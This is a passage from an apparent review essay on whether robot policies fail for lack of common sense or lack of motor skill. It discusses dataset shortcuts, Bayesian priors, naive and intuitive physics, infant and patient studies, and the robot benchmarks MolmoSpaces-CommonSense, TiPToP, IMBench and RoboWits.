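*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 such collections from Open X-Embodiment, a dataset of over a million robot demonstrations. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one collection. Some tasks counted as different may differ only in wording, since the instructions were often similar across collections. The images, however, formed clearly separate clusters, so a policy could often tell from the background which collection an image resembles and use that to narrow down the task.

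Three policies trained on these data seem to have done something similar. In simulation, the team asked them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one collection. All three tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another collection.

Xing and colleagues also derive a formula for how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as camera viewpoint, is associated with the task. For two equally large collections that share no tasks or viewpoints, the normalised mutual information is 4 / (C + 4). The measure ranges from 0, when viewpoint and task are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other. C represents variety within the collections, and is the sum of both collections' task and viewpoint entropies in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per collection, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result is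 about 0.33.

That improvement is smaller than it looks. In the proof, the viewpoint always carries exactly one bit of information about the task, namely which collection the task belongs to. Greater variety makes that bit a smaller share of the total information but doesn't remove it. The bit disappears only if the same tasks or viewpoints appear in both collections.

The team tested these ideas in LIBERO, where they could control the camera. They trained policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and object positions, then tested them on viewpoints from one set paired with object positions from the other. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or narrowing the gap between the sets, generally made the policies rely less on the shortcut. But when the team raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, one policy's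 success in the swapped tests fell to zero because the viewpoints now gave it a separate cue for every task.

They also tested a real arm, using a version of π0 already trained on large-scale robot data. They trained it further on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. The researchers then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials in each condition. They scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

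| Fine-tuning data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With computer-generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object wasn't one of the two bags in the test, so the policy still had no demonstration of the swapped pairings. It seems to have learned from the third object that the camera's position didn't determine the task. The experiment was small and scored by humans, and its training data were designed to create a shortcut. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection.

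### Knowledge as a prior

With underspecification, causal confusion and dataset shortcuts, the demonstrations fit more than one rule, so something else must determine which rule the policy learns. A person would use common sense, knowing that a brake light doesn't cause braking and that the colour of a table has nothing to do with which object somebody wants. The argument for common-sense knowledge is that it would guide a robot towards the right rule in the same way.

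Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise:

P(rule | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | rule) × P(rule)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well a rule accounts for the demonstrations. The second is the prior, which is how plausible the rule was before any demonstrations. In the example with two tables, all three rules have the same likelihood, so the prior alone determines how probable each rule is after the demonstrations. Suppose a learner starts with 20% on "take the named object", 30% on the table rule and 50% on "take the object on the left". After a thousand of the original demonstrations, these figures are unchanged.

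A better prior or a more informative demonstration would improve these odds. A learner that understood what instructions are for might start with a probability of 96% on the rule of taking the named object, and the original demonstrations would not change it. For a more informative demonstration, suppose the instruction on the wooden table is "pick up the bowl", and the demonstrator takes the bowl from the right. If this action has a probability of 99% under the named-object rule and 1% under each of the other two rules, this one demonstration raises the probability of the named-object rule from 20% to about 96% for the learner with the poor prior.

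The argument therefore shows that a policy needs either a good prior or wider data, but not that the prior must be common-sense knowledge. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, demonstrations with a third object eliminated the observed shortcut without adding everyday knowledge. De Haan and colleagues' method found the true causes by trial and error. Even when a policy relies on a prior, that prior can be much simpler than common sense, such as a network design that gives more weight to objects than to the robot's joint angles. Park and Levine changed how well a policy generalised just by rescaling its inputs.

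These remedies arguably did rely on common sense, because the researchers used their own to design them. They had to realise that the camera's position was irrelevant before recording an object from both sides, and to know what a brake light is before masking the dashboard. That doesn't mean the policy itself must have this knowledge, and a sufficiently varied dataset might break the same link without anybody having thought of it.

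A model can also have common-sense knowledge without using it as a prior over rules for action. π0 is built on a VLM, yet it followed the camera instead of the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) suggests how this can happen. It models the probability that a policy chooses action a, given an image o and an instruction l, as proportional to P(a | o) × P(l | a, o). The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. The first factor is a prior over actions rather than rules, and the policy can learn it from narrow robot data. If every demonstration on the wooden table involved the mug, P(a | o) for reaching towards the bowl may be close to zero, and understanding the word "bowl" will hardly help.

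The Bayesian account is a simplification, because a neural network doesn't list rules and assign them probabilities. Its "prior" is the combined effect of its design, its earlier training, the scale of its inputs and the way gradient descent adjusts it. The account also explains little about compounding error. Even a policy that has learned the right rule, has knowledge of what a mug is for and reaches for the right one can drift off course if its training never included recovering from a bad approach.

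The case for common sense is strongest where more varied data would be hard to collect, since even a large dataset can't include every object, room and request. None of these experiments isolated the effect of common-sense knowledge, which would require keeping the robot data the same and varying only that knowledge.

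## What common-sense knowledge does a physical task call for?

To run an experiment that varied only a robot's common-sense knowledge, researchers would first have to decide what that knowledge consists of. Suppose somebody asks for a mug that is full of hot coffee and hidden behind a box. Most people would know without being told that the mug is still there, that tilting it will spill the coffee, and that the person asking would rather take it by the handle.

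### Physical, functional and social knowledge

Passing the mug draws on physical knowledge of how objects behave, functional knowledge of what objects and their parts are for, and social knowledge of what people want and find acceptable.

| Kind | What a person knows | What it changes in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: persistence | The mug still exists when the box hides it | Look behind the box |
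| Physical: containment | Coffee stays in an upright mug and runs out of a tilted one | Keep the mug level |
| Physical: weight | A full mug weighs more than an empty one | Grip more firmly |
| Physical: support | A mug falls if too little of its base is on the table | Put it down well away from the edge |
| Physical: breakage | China breaks on a hard floor | Let go only once the person has hold of it |
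| Functional | The handle is for holding and the rim is for drinking | Keep the gripper off the rim |
| Social | The person doesn't want to burn their fingers | Hold the mug by the body and offer the handle |

A robot with only the physical knowledge might deliver the coffee without spilling a drop, but with a gripper finger in it.

Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), imagine a robot waiter that fetches a glass for a guest's wine and finds that the glass is broken or has a dead cockroach at the bottom. The robot needs physical knowledge to recognise that the broken glass may leak or cut somebody. The glass with the cockroach would still hold wine, so to reject it the robot needs to know what people find acceptable. In another example, a cat runs in front of a cleaning robot. The robot shouldn't run the cat over, sweep it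 up or put it away on a shelf, although it might have the motor skills for all three.

Collecting such knowledge one fact at a time would be slow. Davis and Marcus suspect that a few facts come up constantly and a vast number hardly ever do, a pattern known as a long tail. For example, few texts warn against serving drinks with cockroaches in them, and a robot waiter might need that fact once in years of service. Davis and Marcus add that an intelligent robot would presumably infer the fact from more general knowledge rather than store it.

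### Naive physics

Everyday physical knowledge is often called naive physics. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler wrote in 1921 that physics exists in a scientific and a non-scientific form, and that the non-scientific form "constantly determines our whole behaviour". According to the philosophical essay *Naive Physics*, Otto Lipmann and Hellmuth Bogen developed this idea in a 1923 book, treating naive physics as a capacity for intelligent action.

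The computer scientist Patrick Hayes wanted to write it down. In *The Naive Physics Manifesto* (1979), he proposed a formal theory of the everyday physical world, expressed in logic and organised into clusters of related concepts such as support, liquids, and inside and outside. He advised researchers not to build programs until the theory was largely complete, because the compromises needed to make a program run would distort it. A rule in this style might read:

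In(x, c, t₁) ∧ Closed(c, t₁, t₂) → In(x, c, t₂)

If an object is inside a container and the container stays closed, the object stays inside. This rule works for biscuits in a tin or coffee in a flask, whatever their shape and however much somebody shakes them. But a closed paper bag can leak and a closed box can break, so the rule needs more conditions, each of which depends on further knowledge about materials.

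Hayes imagined a committee whose members would each formalise one cluster. It never met, and very few researchers took up the project. Davis and Marcus identify obstacles to such work. One is deciding how general a rule should be. Sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, but it is unclear whether the same rule should cover a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, or a pin put into water, where the hole fills at once. Another is that a small amount of common-sense reasoning has little practical value, so the benefits come only after most of the work.

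### What infants know about objects

People learn most of their naive physics without anybody writing it down. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about eight months did not search for a toy after he covered it. He concluded that they didn't yet understand that hidden objects continue to exist. However, an infant might know where the toy is and still be unable to plan the movements to uncover it.

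Later researchers measured how long infants look at an event, which requires no skill with the hands. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman let infants get used to a screen that swung through a half-circle like a drawbridge. They then put a box in its path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it. In the other, it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the second event, although they had already seen that movement many times. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there and block the screen. Critics replied that infants may simply prefer to watch a screen that moves further.

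Baillargeon (2002) concludes from a larger body of experiments that young infants understand the physical world far better than Piaget thought possible. Elizabeth Spelke argues that some of this knowledge is innate, and that infants start with a few core principles about objects. Hespos and vanMarle (2012), in *Physics for infants*, review three of these principles, which are solidity (objects don't pass through each other), continuity (they don't jump from place to place) and cohesion (they stay in one piece). By about six months, according to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, infants have separate expectations for solid objects and liquids.

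Baillargeon's own account gives learning a larger role. In her experiments on support, three-month-olds expect a box to stay up if it touches a platform anywhere, even on the side. At around five months they expect it to fall unless it is on top, and at around six and a half months they also consider how much of its base is supported. This knowledge, like a robot's skill, doesn't always carry over to a closely related case. Hespos and Baillargeon reported in 2001 that infants of four and a half months looked longer when a tall object disappeared behind a short screen, but not when it disappeared into an equally short container. Infants didn't react to the container until about seven and a half months.

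Infants may also notice an impossible event years before they can use the same knowledge to act. In *Where's the ball?* (2000), Berthier and colleagues rolled a ball down a ramp behind a panel with four doors. The ball stopped at a wall whose top was visible above the panel. When asked to find the ball, two-year-olds chose doors almost at random, while many three-year-olds chose correctly. The younger children may have struggled because they had to work out where the ball was before they saw it, whereas an infant in a looking experiment only has to react to what has already happened.

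### Mental simulation or rules?

Psychologists disagree about how adults make physical predictions. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, propose that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. It starts with a rough three-dimensional model of the scene, including properties such as weight that nobody can see directly. It then advances the model in short steps. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* (2024), write each step as

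s_{t+1} ~ Φ(s_t)

where s_t is the state of the scene at time t and Φ is the engine. The symbol ~ means that the next state is a random draw from those the engine treats as possible. A person runs the engine a few times from slightly different starting states and judges how likely an outcome is by how often it occurs.

Suppose a mug's centre of gravity is half a centimetre inside the edge of a table. According to exact physics, the mug will stay up if nothing disturbs it. But if a person's estimate of its position has a standard deviation of one centimetre, the mug will fall in about 31% of the simulations because its centre of gravity will be past the edge. The engine's error is useful here, since it would lead most people to push the mug further in.

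To test the idea, Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether each would fall. The average ratings correlated at 0.92 with simulations that included small uncertainties about the blocks' positions and the forces on them, but at only 0.64 when the same simulator used exact information. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it very likely to fall, in line with the simulations that included uncertainty. The researchers chose the amounts of uncertainty that best fitted the ratings, which favours the model. However, nearby values also worked well, and the researchers kept the fitted values for later experiments.

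The rival account is that people rely on rules or heuristics. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* gives the example of someone who sees a half-supported cup fall off a kitchen table and then expects a half-supported plate to fall too.

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is at most a small part of physical reasoning. If somebody violently shakes a closed box of objects, the objects' paths are very hard to compute, but anyone can tell that the objects are still inside, because things in a closed container stay there. Simulation also needs a fully specified starting point, but people can reason without one. Someone who doesn't know how eels swim still knows that an eel will stay in a closed tank, and someone who hasn't yet chosen a dining table knows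 that they can't carry it home on a bicycle.

Some experiments support this argument. When people predicted which of two targets a bouncing ball would reach first, a noisy simulation usually matched their guesses. But when the ball had to pass through one target to reach the other, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted, presumably because they had noticed that no other outcome was possible.

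Davis and Marcus also point to large, systematic errors that noisy perception can't easily explain. People misjudge balance beams, although these follow the same physics as towers of blocks. When people draw the path a swinging pendulum's weight would take if its string were cut, they often aren't even roughly right. They do much better when they have to place a bucket to catch the weight.

Smith and colleagues reply that people make many of these errors when they are shown abstract diagrams or asked for explanations, which may engage a different mental system from the one that predicts realistic events. They also dispute that simulation is too slow. In one experiment, people seemed to need only two to four simulations per decision, and people may simplify objects as game engines do. A rough box around a falling vase is enough to judge when it will hit the floor, but picking the vase up by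 its handle requires a more detailed shape that includes the hole in the handle.

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) presents another challenge. Participants rated two physical events together, such as one ball hitting another and the second ball reaching a goal, as more likely than one of those events alone. Counting simulations can't produce this result, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. Bass and colleagues (2022) respond that people simulate only the objects they consider relevant. If a question doesn't mention the first ball, people may leave it out, and the second ball then seems less likely to move.

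These replies explain much of the evidence, but they also make the theory harder to refute, because supporters can attribute an error to a simplification or to another mental system. Brain imaging doesn't settle whether people use simulation or rules either. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* reports that regions involved in physical judgement respond more strongly to unstable scenes than to stable ones, as simulation predicts, but applying a set of rules might also require more processing for an unstable scene. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that rules could be about as flexible as simulation if they described general physical behaviour instead of particular scenarios.

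Physical tasks most likely call for a mixture of simple rules and predictions. For carrying coffee, the rule "keep the mug upright" may be enough. Pouring half of the coffee into another mug requires predicting how the flow changes with the tilt, which a simple rule doesn't do.

### Affordances and the body

In both the simulation and rule-based accounts, a person reasons about an object before acting on it. The psychologist James Gibson denied that this was generally necessary. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that people directly perceive affordances, the actions an object makes possible. On this view, a person looking at a mug sees that it can be grasped, without first building a mental model of it and working out what to do with it.

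Affordances depend on the body. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres can't close around a mug 9 centimetres wide, but it may still be able to grip the handle. People are sensitive to such limits. William Warren found in 1984 that both tall and short people judged a step too high to climb normally when it exceeded about 88% of their leg length.

Gibson's account works best for actions that depend on size, shape and position. He extended it to postboxes, saying that for people who live somewhere with a postal service, a postbox affords posting letters. But the shape of a postbox doesn't show that somebody will collect the letter. Similarly, the shape of a mug may show that it can be lifted by the rim, but not that the person waiting for it would object to this.

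Karen Adolph's experiments with infants show how closely the perception of affordances can depend on practice. In *Specificity of Learning* (2000), she tested infants of about nine months at the edge of a gap, with a toy on the far side. The infants had long experience of sitting but had only recently learned to crawl. When sitting, they judged well how far they could lean and avoided gaps that were too wide. When crawling, they tried to cross gaps that were much too wide, and an experimenter had to catch them.

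Adolph's *Learning in the Development of Infant Locomotion* (1997) followed infants on adjustable slopes. New crawlers plunged down slopes that were far too steep, but over several weeks they learned to judge which ones they could manage. When they began to walk, they made the same mistakes again. Some refused to crawl down a steep slope, then walked straight over its edge when an experimenter stood them up at the top.

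These infants can't have learned a general fact such as "steep slopes are dangerous", or they would have used it in both postures. They were careful in the practised posture even though an adult always caught them, so not minding a fall doesn't explain the difference either. Adolph thinks infants learn to judge what they can do with the balance they have in a particular posture, and have to learn this again for a new one. If the same is roughly true of robots, knowing what one gripper can do with a mug may be little help with another gripper.

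### Tool use after brain damage

People can also lose their knowledge of what a tool is for and still have some ability to work out how to use it. In *The role of conceptual knowledge in object use* (2000), Hodges, Bozeat and colleagues tested nine patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. The patients misused many familiar objects, and those who knew less about the objects generally used them worse. The patients did better when an object's shape suggested its purpose.

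The same patients performed normally on a mechanical puzzle in which they had to choose one of several tools and use it to lift a cylinder out of its socket. The tools were unfamiliar, so the patients had to see which one would hook onto the cylinder. They had largely lost their functional knowledge but could still reason about how parts fit together.

Goldenberg and Hagmann developed this puzzle for *Tool use and mechanical problem solving in apraxia* (1998), which compared 42 patients with damage to the left side of the brain, 22 with damage to the right, and 22 healthy people. Apraxia is a difficulty with skilled actions that weakness or paralysis can't explain. The patients with left-sided damage did worse than the healthy group at choosing and using new tools, miming the use of familiar tools, and using those familiar tools. Their scores on these tests were correlated, but some individuals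 failed one test and passed another.

The group results are therefore not the exact opposite of the pattern in semantic dementia. Hodges, Spatt and Patterson (1999) describe a clearer case, a patient whose corticobasal degeneration, a brain disease, had damaged the parietal lobes, towards the back and top of the brain. This patient knew what familiar objects were for almost as well as healthy people did, but used them badly and did poorly on the puzzle. Two patients with semantic dementia in the same study solved the puzzle easily despite having lost much of that knowledge. Three patients are a small sample, but these opposite patterns are hard to explain if knowing what objects are for and solving the puzzle depend on a single ability that is merely weaker in some people than in others.

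François Osiurak and colleagues explain such findings with the technical-reasoning hypothesis. In *Tool use and affordance* (2016), Osiurak and Badets argue that people use tools, including familiar ones, mainly by reasoning about mechanical effects such as cutting, levering and pouring. Someone with an unfamiliar jug can work out that the liquid will pour over the lowest part of the rim, and then choose a movement that tilts the jug that way. Functional knowledge helps them decide which object is usually used for the job and where to find one.

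Laurel Buxbaum objected in *Learning, remembering, and predicting how to use tools* (2017) that people also store information about the movements that go with familiar tools, and that reasoning works alongside these memories. Her view would explain why people don't seem to work out the mechanics of a mug every time they use one. The puzzle with unfamiliar tools doesn't help us choose between the two positions, since nobody has stored movements for a tool they have never seen. On both views, knowing an object's name and purpose is not enough to use it.

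### Separable abilities

The evidence from patients and infants suggests that "common sense" covers several abilities, and that having one doesn't guarantee having the others. These abilities may divide more finely than the three kinds of knowledge in the mug example. Within physical knowledge, for instance, people can catch a pendulum's weight but can't draw its path. *When it all falls down* finds that intuitive physics is more than spatial ability or working memory, so a good grasp of where everything is would not amount to knowing what will happen to it.

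Some of these abilities are hard to put into words. Davis and Marcus describe the knowledge behind common-sense reasoning as "largely unverbalized". *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* notes that people who can stack dishes in elaborate arrangements struggle to explain how gravity works in basic situations.

Knowledge that people can put into words may also fail to guide their actions. Davis and Marcus quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced scuba diver who offered to fetch weight belts from a boat for herself and two friends. She put on her own, took one in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She knew that the belts were heavy and that her own was adjusted to make her barely buoyant. She could explain the mistake afterwards, but she hadn't thought of this when she needed to.

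Anyone who wants to give a robot common sense has to decide which ability it lacks. People can explain in a sentence that they prefer to take a hot mug by the handle, but few could say how hard to squeeze a full one, even though they adjust their grip as they lift it.

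## Do robots fail for lack of common sense or for lack of skill?

Suppose somebody asks a robot for a mug of hot coffee, and the robot grips the mug by the rim. The robot may lack the knowledge that people drink from there, or it may have aimed for the body of the mug and missed. Most benchmarks would record the same failure either way. The survey *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) finds that they mainly measure overall success, without separating poor planning from unreliable memory, badly combined skills or an inability to recover from mistakes.

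Researchers who want to separate these causes distinguish reasoning failures, in which the robot attempts the wrong thing, from execution failures, in which it attempts the right thing and does it badly. In the simplest case, the success rate S is a product:

S = c × e

Here c is the probability that the robot makes the right choice, and e is the probability that it then carries out that choice. A robot that chooses the right one of two mugs half the time, and lifts its chosen mug 40% of the time, succeeds in 20% of attempts. Always choosing the right mug would double its success rate to 40%, but it would still fail to lift the mug in the other 60% of attempts. A large gain from better reasoning therefore doesn't show that poor reasoning caused most of the failures.

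### MolmoSpaces-CommonSense

In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated household tasks based on ideas from developmental psychology, including affordances and object permanence (the understanding that hidden objects still exist). They tested five policies zero-shot: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, MolmoAct2 (another VLA) and DreamZero (a WAM). The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the five.

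| Task | What makes it hard | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Other objects surround it | 2.8–18.0% |
| Pick up an object | Other objects lie on top of it | 2.8–14.0% |
| Pick up an object | It is in a closed drawer | 0% |
| Pack several objects into a box | They surround one another | 2.2–12.1% |
| Pack several objects into a box | They lie in a pile | 4.3–14.2% |
| Pick up an object by the right part | The request only hints at the part, as in "pick up the hot pan" | 9.4–26.6% |
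| Stack two to four blocks | Larger blocks must go below smaller ones | 0.1–0.2% |
| Pick up the mug that hides a ball | Two mugs drop, and one covers the ball | 0–0.3% |

A planner with full information solved every scene, but only because Guru and colleagues discarded the scenes it couldn't solve. It was given the location of everything in the scene and a stored list of possible grasps for each object. Its perfect score shows that the arm can physically do the tasks, but not that a policy could do them from camera images. There is no human score for comparison.

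The simulation seems to predict how real robots perform reasonably well, at least in clutter. Guru and colleagues compared it with 295 attempts on real arms. The five policies ranked in the same order in both, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.79.

#### Picking up a pan by the handle

To separate reasoning from execution, Guru and colleagues reran the pan task in the same scenes but accepted a grasp on any part of the object. Success roughly doubled for every policy, so the policies could often lift the object but held it by the wrong part in about half of those lifts.

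With the best policy, the robot grasped the object correctly in about a quarter of attempts, lifted it by the wrong part in another quarter, and failed to lift it in half. Failing to lift the object was therefore a bigger problem than choosing the wrong part.

The researchers also varied the wording. Some instructions hinted at the right part ("pick up the hot pan"), some named it ("pick up the pan by the handle") and some did neither ("pick up the pan"). The wording made little difference. If the policies had only lacked the knowledge that hot pans should be held by the handle, naming the handle should have helped. More likely, they didn't connect the word "handle" with a place to put the gripper. They may also have been bad at gripping handles. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't measure how often a policy succeeded when it clearly aimed for one.

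#### Choosing an object in clutter

Every policy succeeded less than half as often with five or more objects near the target as with none. To find out why, Guru and colleagues watched recordings of about 200 attempts each by π0.5, DreamZero and MolmoAct2, and sorted them by outcome. Almost all of the decline between sparse and cluttered scenes came from policies going for the wrong object.

Robots went for the wrong object in 157 of the 519 failed attempts, less than a third. In 177 others they touched nothing they could have picked up, in 159 they failed to grasp the right object, and in 26 they hit clutter on the way to the target. Sorting the failures took some judgement, because a touch was enough to count as going for the wrong object, and the researchers had to decide whether a robot that bumped into a neighbouring cup had been aiming for it.

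Guru and colleagues tried using VLMs to do this sorting, giving them a picture of the target and eight frames from each attempt. The best model's labels matched the human labels only 52% of the time on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's VLM for robotics, labelled 62 of the 92 successful attempts as failed grasps. Recognising what happened in a cluttered scene is evidently hard even for a model that doesn't have to move anything, although eight still frames may not show enough.

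#### Remembering where the ball is

The ball is visible for a moment before the mugs fall. None of the five policies keeps a memory of earlier images, so none has the information needed to choose the right mug once the ball is out of sight. They fail because of this design, and their failure doesn't show whether a policy with a memory would represent the ball as still there.

But lack of memory doesn't fully explain scores of 0.3% or less. A policy that lifted one of the two mugs at random would be right half the time. Unless the policies consistently chose the wrong mug, they must rarely have lifted either one.

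Guru and colleagues also tested a modular system in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 remembered the ball and pointed to a mug, and a separate grasping policy picked up that mug. The system succeeded in 28.2% of attempts, compared with 17.3% when the same grasping policy was used but the mug was chosen at random.

These figures give a rough estimate of c and e, assuming both mugs were equally easy to pick up. A random choice is right half the time, so e is about 17.3 / 0.5 = 34.6%. With memory, c is then about 28.2 / 34.6, or 82%. In 100 attempts, the system would lift the right mug about 28 times, lift the wrong mug about 6 times and fail to lift either mug about 65 times. Memory helped, but most of the remaining failures were failures to grasp.

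### Missing training data

Guru and colleagues suspect the main cause is a lack of suitable training data. All five policies had been fine-tuned on the DROID dataset (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Over a year, 50 data collectors at 13 institutions steered identical robot arms through 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes, totalling 350 hours. The instructions contain 86 different verbs. The project encouraged collectors to choose scenes with "a healthy amount of clutter".

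To measure clutter, Guru and colleagues had an AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, count the objects within one and a half target-widths of the target in 396 random demonstrations.

| Objects near the target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demonstrations | 13.6% | 27.5% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 8.1% | 9.3% |

Dense clutter is uncommon in DROID, but if the sample is representative, about 7,000 demonstrations have five or more objects near the target. Missing data is a more likely explanation for the failures with the pan and with hidden objects, because DROID's instructions almost never say where to grip something or mention an object that is out of sight. A policy that has rarely seen "by the handle" paired with a movement has had little chance to learn what the phrase requires.

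Guru and colleagues also argue that policies with different architectures fail in the same scenes. π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero each attempted the same 1,000 scenes in which other objects surround the target. All three succeeded in 38 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if their successes had been independent.

This is good evidence that some scenes are harder than others for all three policies, but weak evidence about why. Suppose a third of the scenes are easy enough for each policy to succeed half the time, and the rest are impossible. Each policy would then succeed in about 17% of scenes, close to the real figures. All three would succeed together in about 42 scenes, compared with only 4.6 if their successes were independent. Policies with entirely different training data could produce this pattern if the same scenes were easy for all of them. A better test would compare policies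 with the same architecture but different training data.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes the failures to architecture instead, arguing that turning a VLM into a fast robot controller degrades its grasp of meaning. In one test, a robot had to take either the red or the blue object, and every position and movement was familiar from training. After the researchers swapped the objects' positions, GR00T-N1.6 reached for the correct one in 5% of attempts, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to move down whenever the instruction contained "red". Poor motor skill can't explain that result, but gaps in the training data can, since more varied demonstrations might have prevented this shortcut.

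A policy might lack common sense or skill because of missing data, so missing data is also not strictly an alternative explanation to either.

### TiPToP, a planner without robot training data

Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, describe a system that needs no robot demonstrations. It works in several steps:

- A stereo camera on the robot's wrist takes one pair of images, from which a depth model reconstructs the scene in three dimensions.
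- Another model proposes grasps, while a VLM identifies the objects and translates the instruction into a goal such as On(crackers, tray).
- A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without collisions. If a can blocks the crackers, the planner can add a step that moves the can.
- The arm carries out the whole plan without looking again.

On MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, Guru and colleagues found that TiPToP succeeded nearly twice as often as the best trained policy when other objects surrounded the target, but its performance also fell considerably as clutter increased. TiPToP was never trained on DROID, so a shortage of clutter in that dataset can't explain the decline.

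Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, in simulation and on real arms.

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| With distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Requiring interpretation, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Total | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

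The developers ran some of these trials themselves. The gap was smaller in the 75 trials run by an outside team, with 42 successes for TiPToP and 27 for π0.5.

π0.5 did slightly better on the simple tasks, so its low scores elsewhere probably aren't due to a general inability to pick things up. It struggled when it had to work out which object to move or in what order to do things. However, the harder tasks also involved tighter spaces and longer sequences, which demand more skill.

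TiPToP's failures are easier to trace because it has separate parts. In another 173 trials, Shen and colleagues attributed 31 of the 55 failures to bad grasps, 13 to errors in the reconstructed shapes, 6 to the VLM and 5 to the planner. When the VLM had identified the objects and the goal, most failures came from geometry and contact. The robot could have recovered from many of the bad grasps if it had looked again and retried, as π0.5 can.

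### IMBench: from understanding to movement

MolmoSpaces-CommonSense measures a policy's understanding only through its movements. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding, planning and movement separately. Each of its 35 simulated tasks involves a physical complication. For example, the robot can't grip a thin plate lying flat on a table until it slides the plate partly over the edge.

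The researchers first asked vision-language models (VLMs) to identify the catch in each task, then to propose a plan, and people graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% for understanding and 69.5% for planning. When it had to carry out 16 of the tasks by choosing from a set of ready-made movements, it succeeded in only 11.3% of attempts. Giving it the objects' exact positions raised this to 18.8%, so trouble locating objects explains only a small part of the gap between planning and execution.

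GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on only three of the 16 tasks. It toppled a row of dominoes every time, which doesn't require a precise push, but never completed a task that required precise alignment, timing or balance. The scores for planning and movement aren't directly comparable, because the movement test covered fewer than half of the tasks. A plan can also sound right but omit important details. When the robot had to catch a sliding object, most of the VLMs understood the problem but left essential timing and tracking steps out of their plans.

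Trained policies did poorly too. π0.5 succeeded in about 1% of attempts zero-shot and 15% after fine-tuning. A diffusion policy trained from scratch, with no knowledge from the web, averaged 24%. When Maurya and colleagues shifted the centre of mass of an object the robot had to balance, π0.5's success rate dropped from 71% to 12%. The policy had learned to balance one object without learning to adjust to a different weight distribution. This could equally be a gap in physical knowledge or a motor skill that is too narrow, and for balancing it is not obvious that the two differ.

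### RoboWits: when the usual solution stops working

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms in *RoboWits*, then altered them to make 200 in total. In one original task, a cube lies at the bottom of a narrow cup, and the robot can tip it out. In an altered version, the cup is fixed to the table, so the robot has to scoop the cube out with a long spoon. Other alterations add a misleading tool or irrelevant objects.

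The table shows average success on ten of the original tasks and their altered versions. The π0 and π0.5 policies had trained on 50 demonstrations of each original task.

| System | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 13.4% | 9.3% |
| π0.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra controlling the arms, with no training on the tasks | 35.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o planning with full information, scripted movements | 7.0% | 4.8% |
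| GPT-4o planning with full information, perfect movements | 60.8% | 44.4% |

When GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did the planning, replacing scripted movements with perfect ones raised success on the original tasks from 7.0% to 60.8%, so poor execution caused most of the scripted version's failures. But even with perfect movements and full information, the planner failed more than half of the altered tasks, so reasoning mattered too. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did only slightly better on those tasks, at 47.3%.

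Even this comparison doesn't test reasoning alone. The planner with perfect movements never solved the original domino task, which π0 completed in 86% of trials. The planner may have failed to work out where to push, or its list of movements may not have included a suitable push.

Lin and colleagues also examined 100 failures by trained policies on altered tasks. In tasks where the usual solution no longer worked, 63% of the failures involved a strategy that could not succeed, such as repeatedly pushing an object fixed to the table. In tasks with a misleading tool, 70% did. Sound attempts that failed in execution, such as by dropping the object, made up only 6% of failures in the first type of task and 12% in the second.

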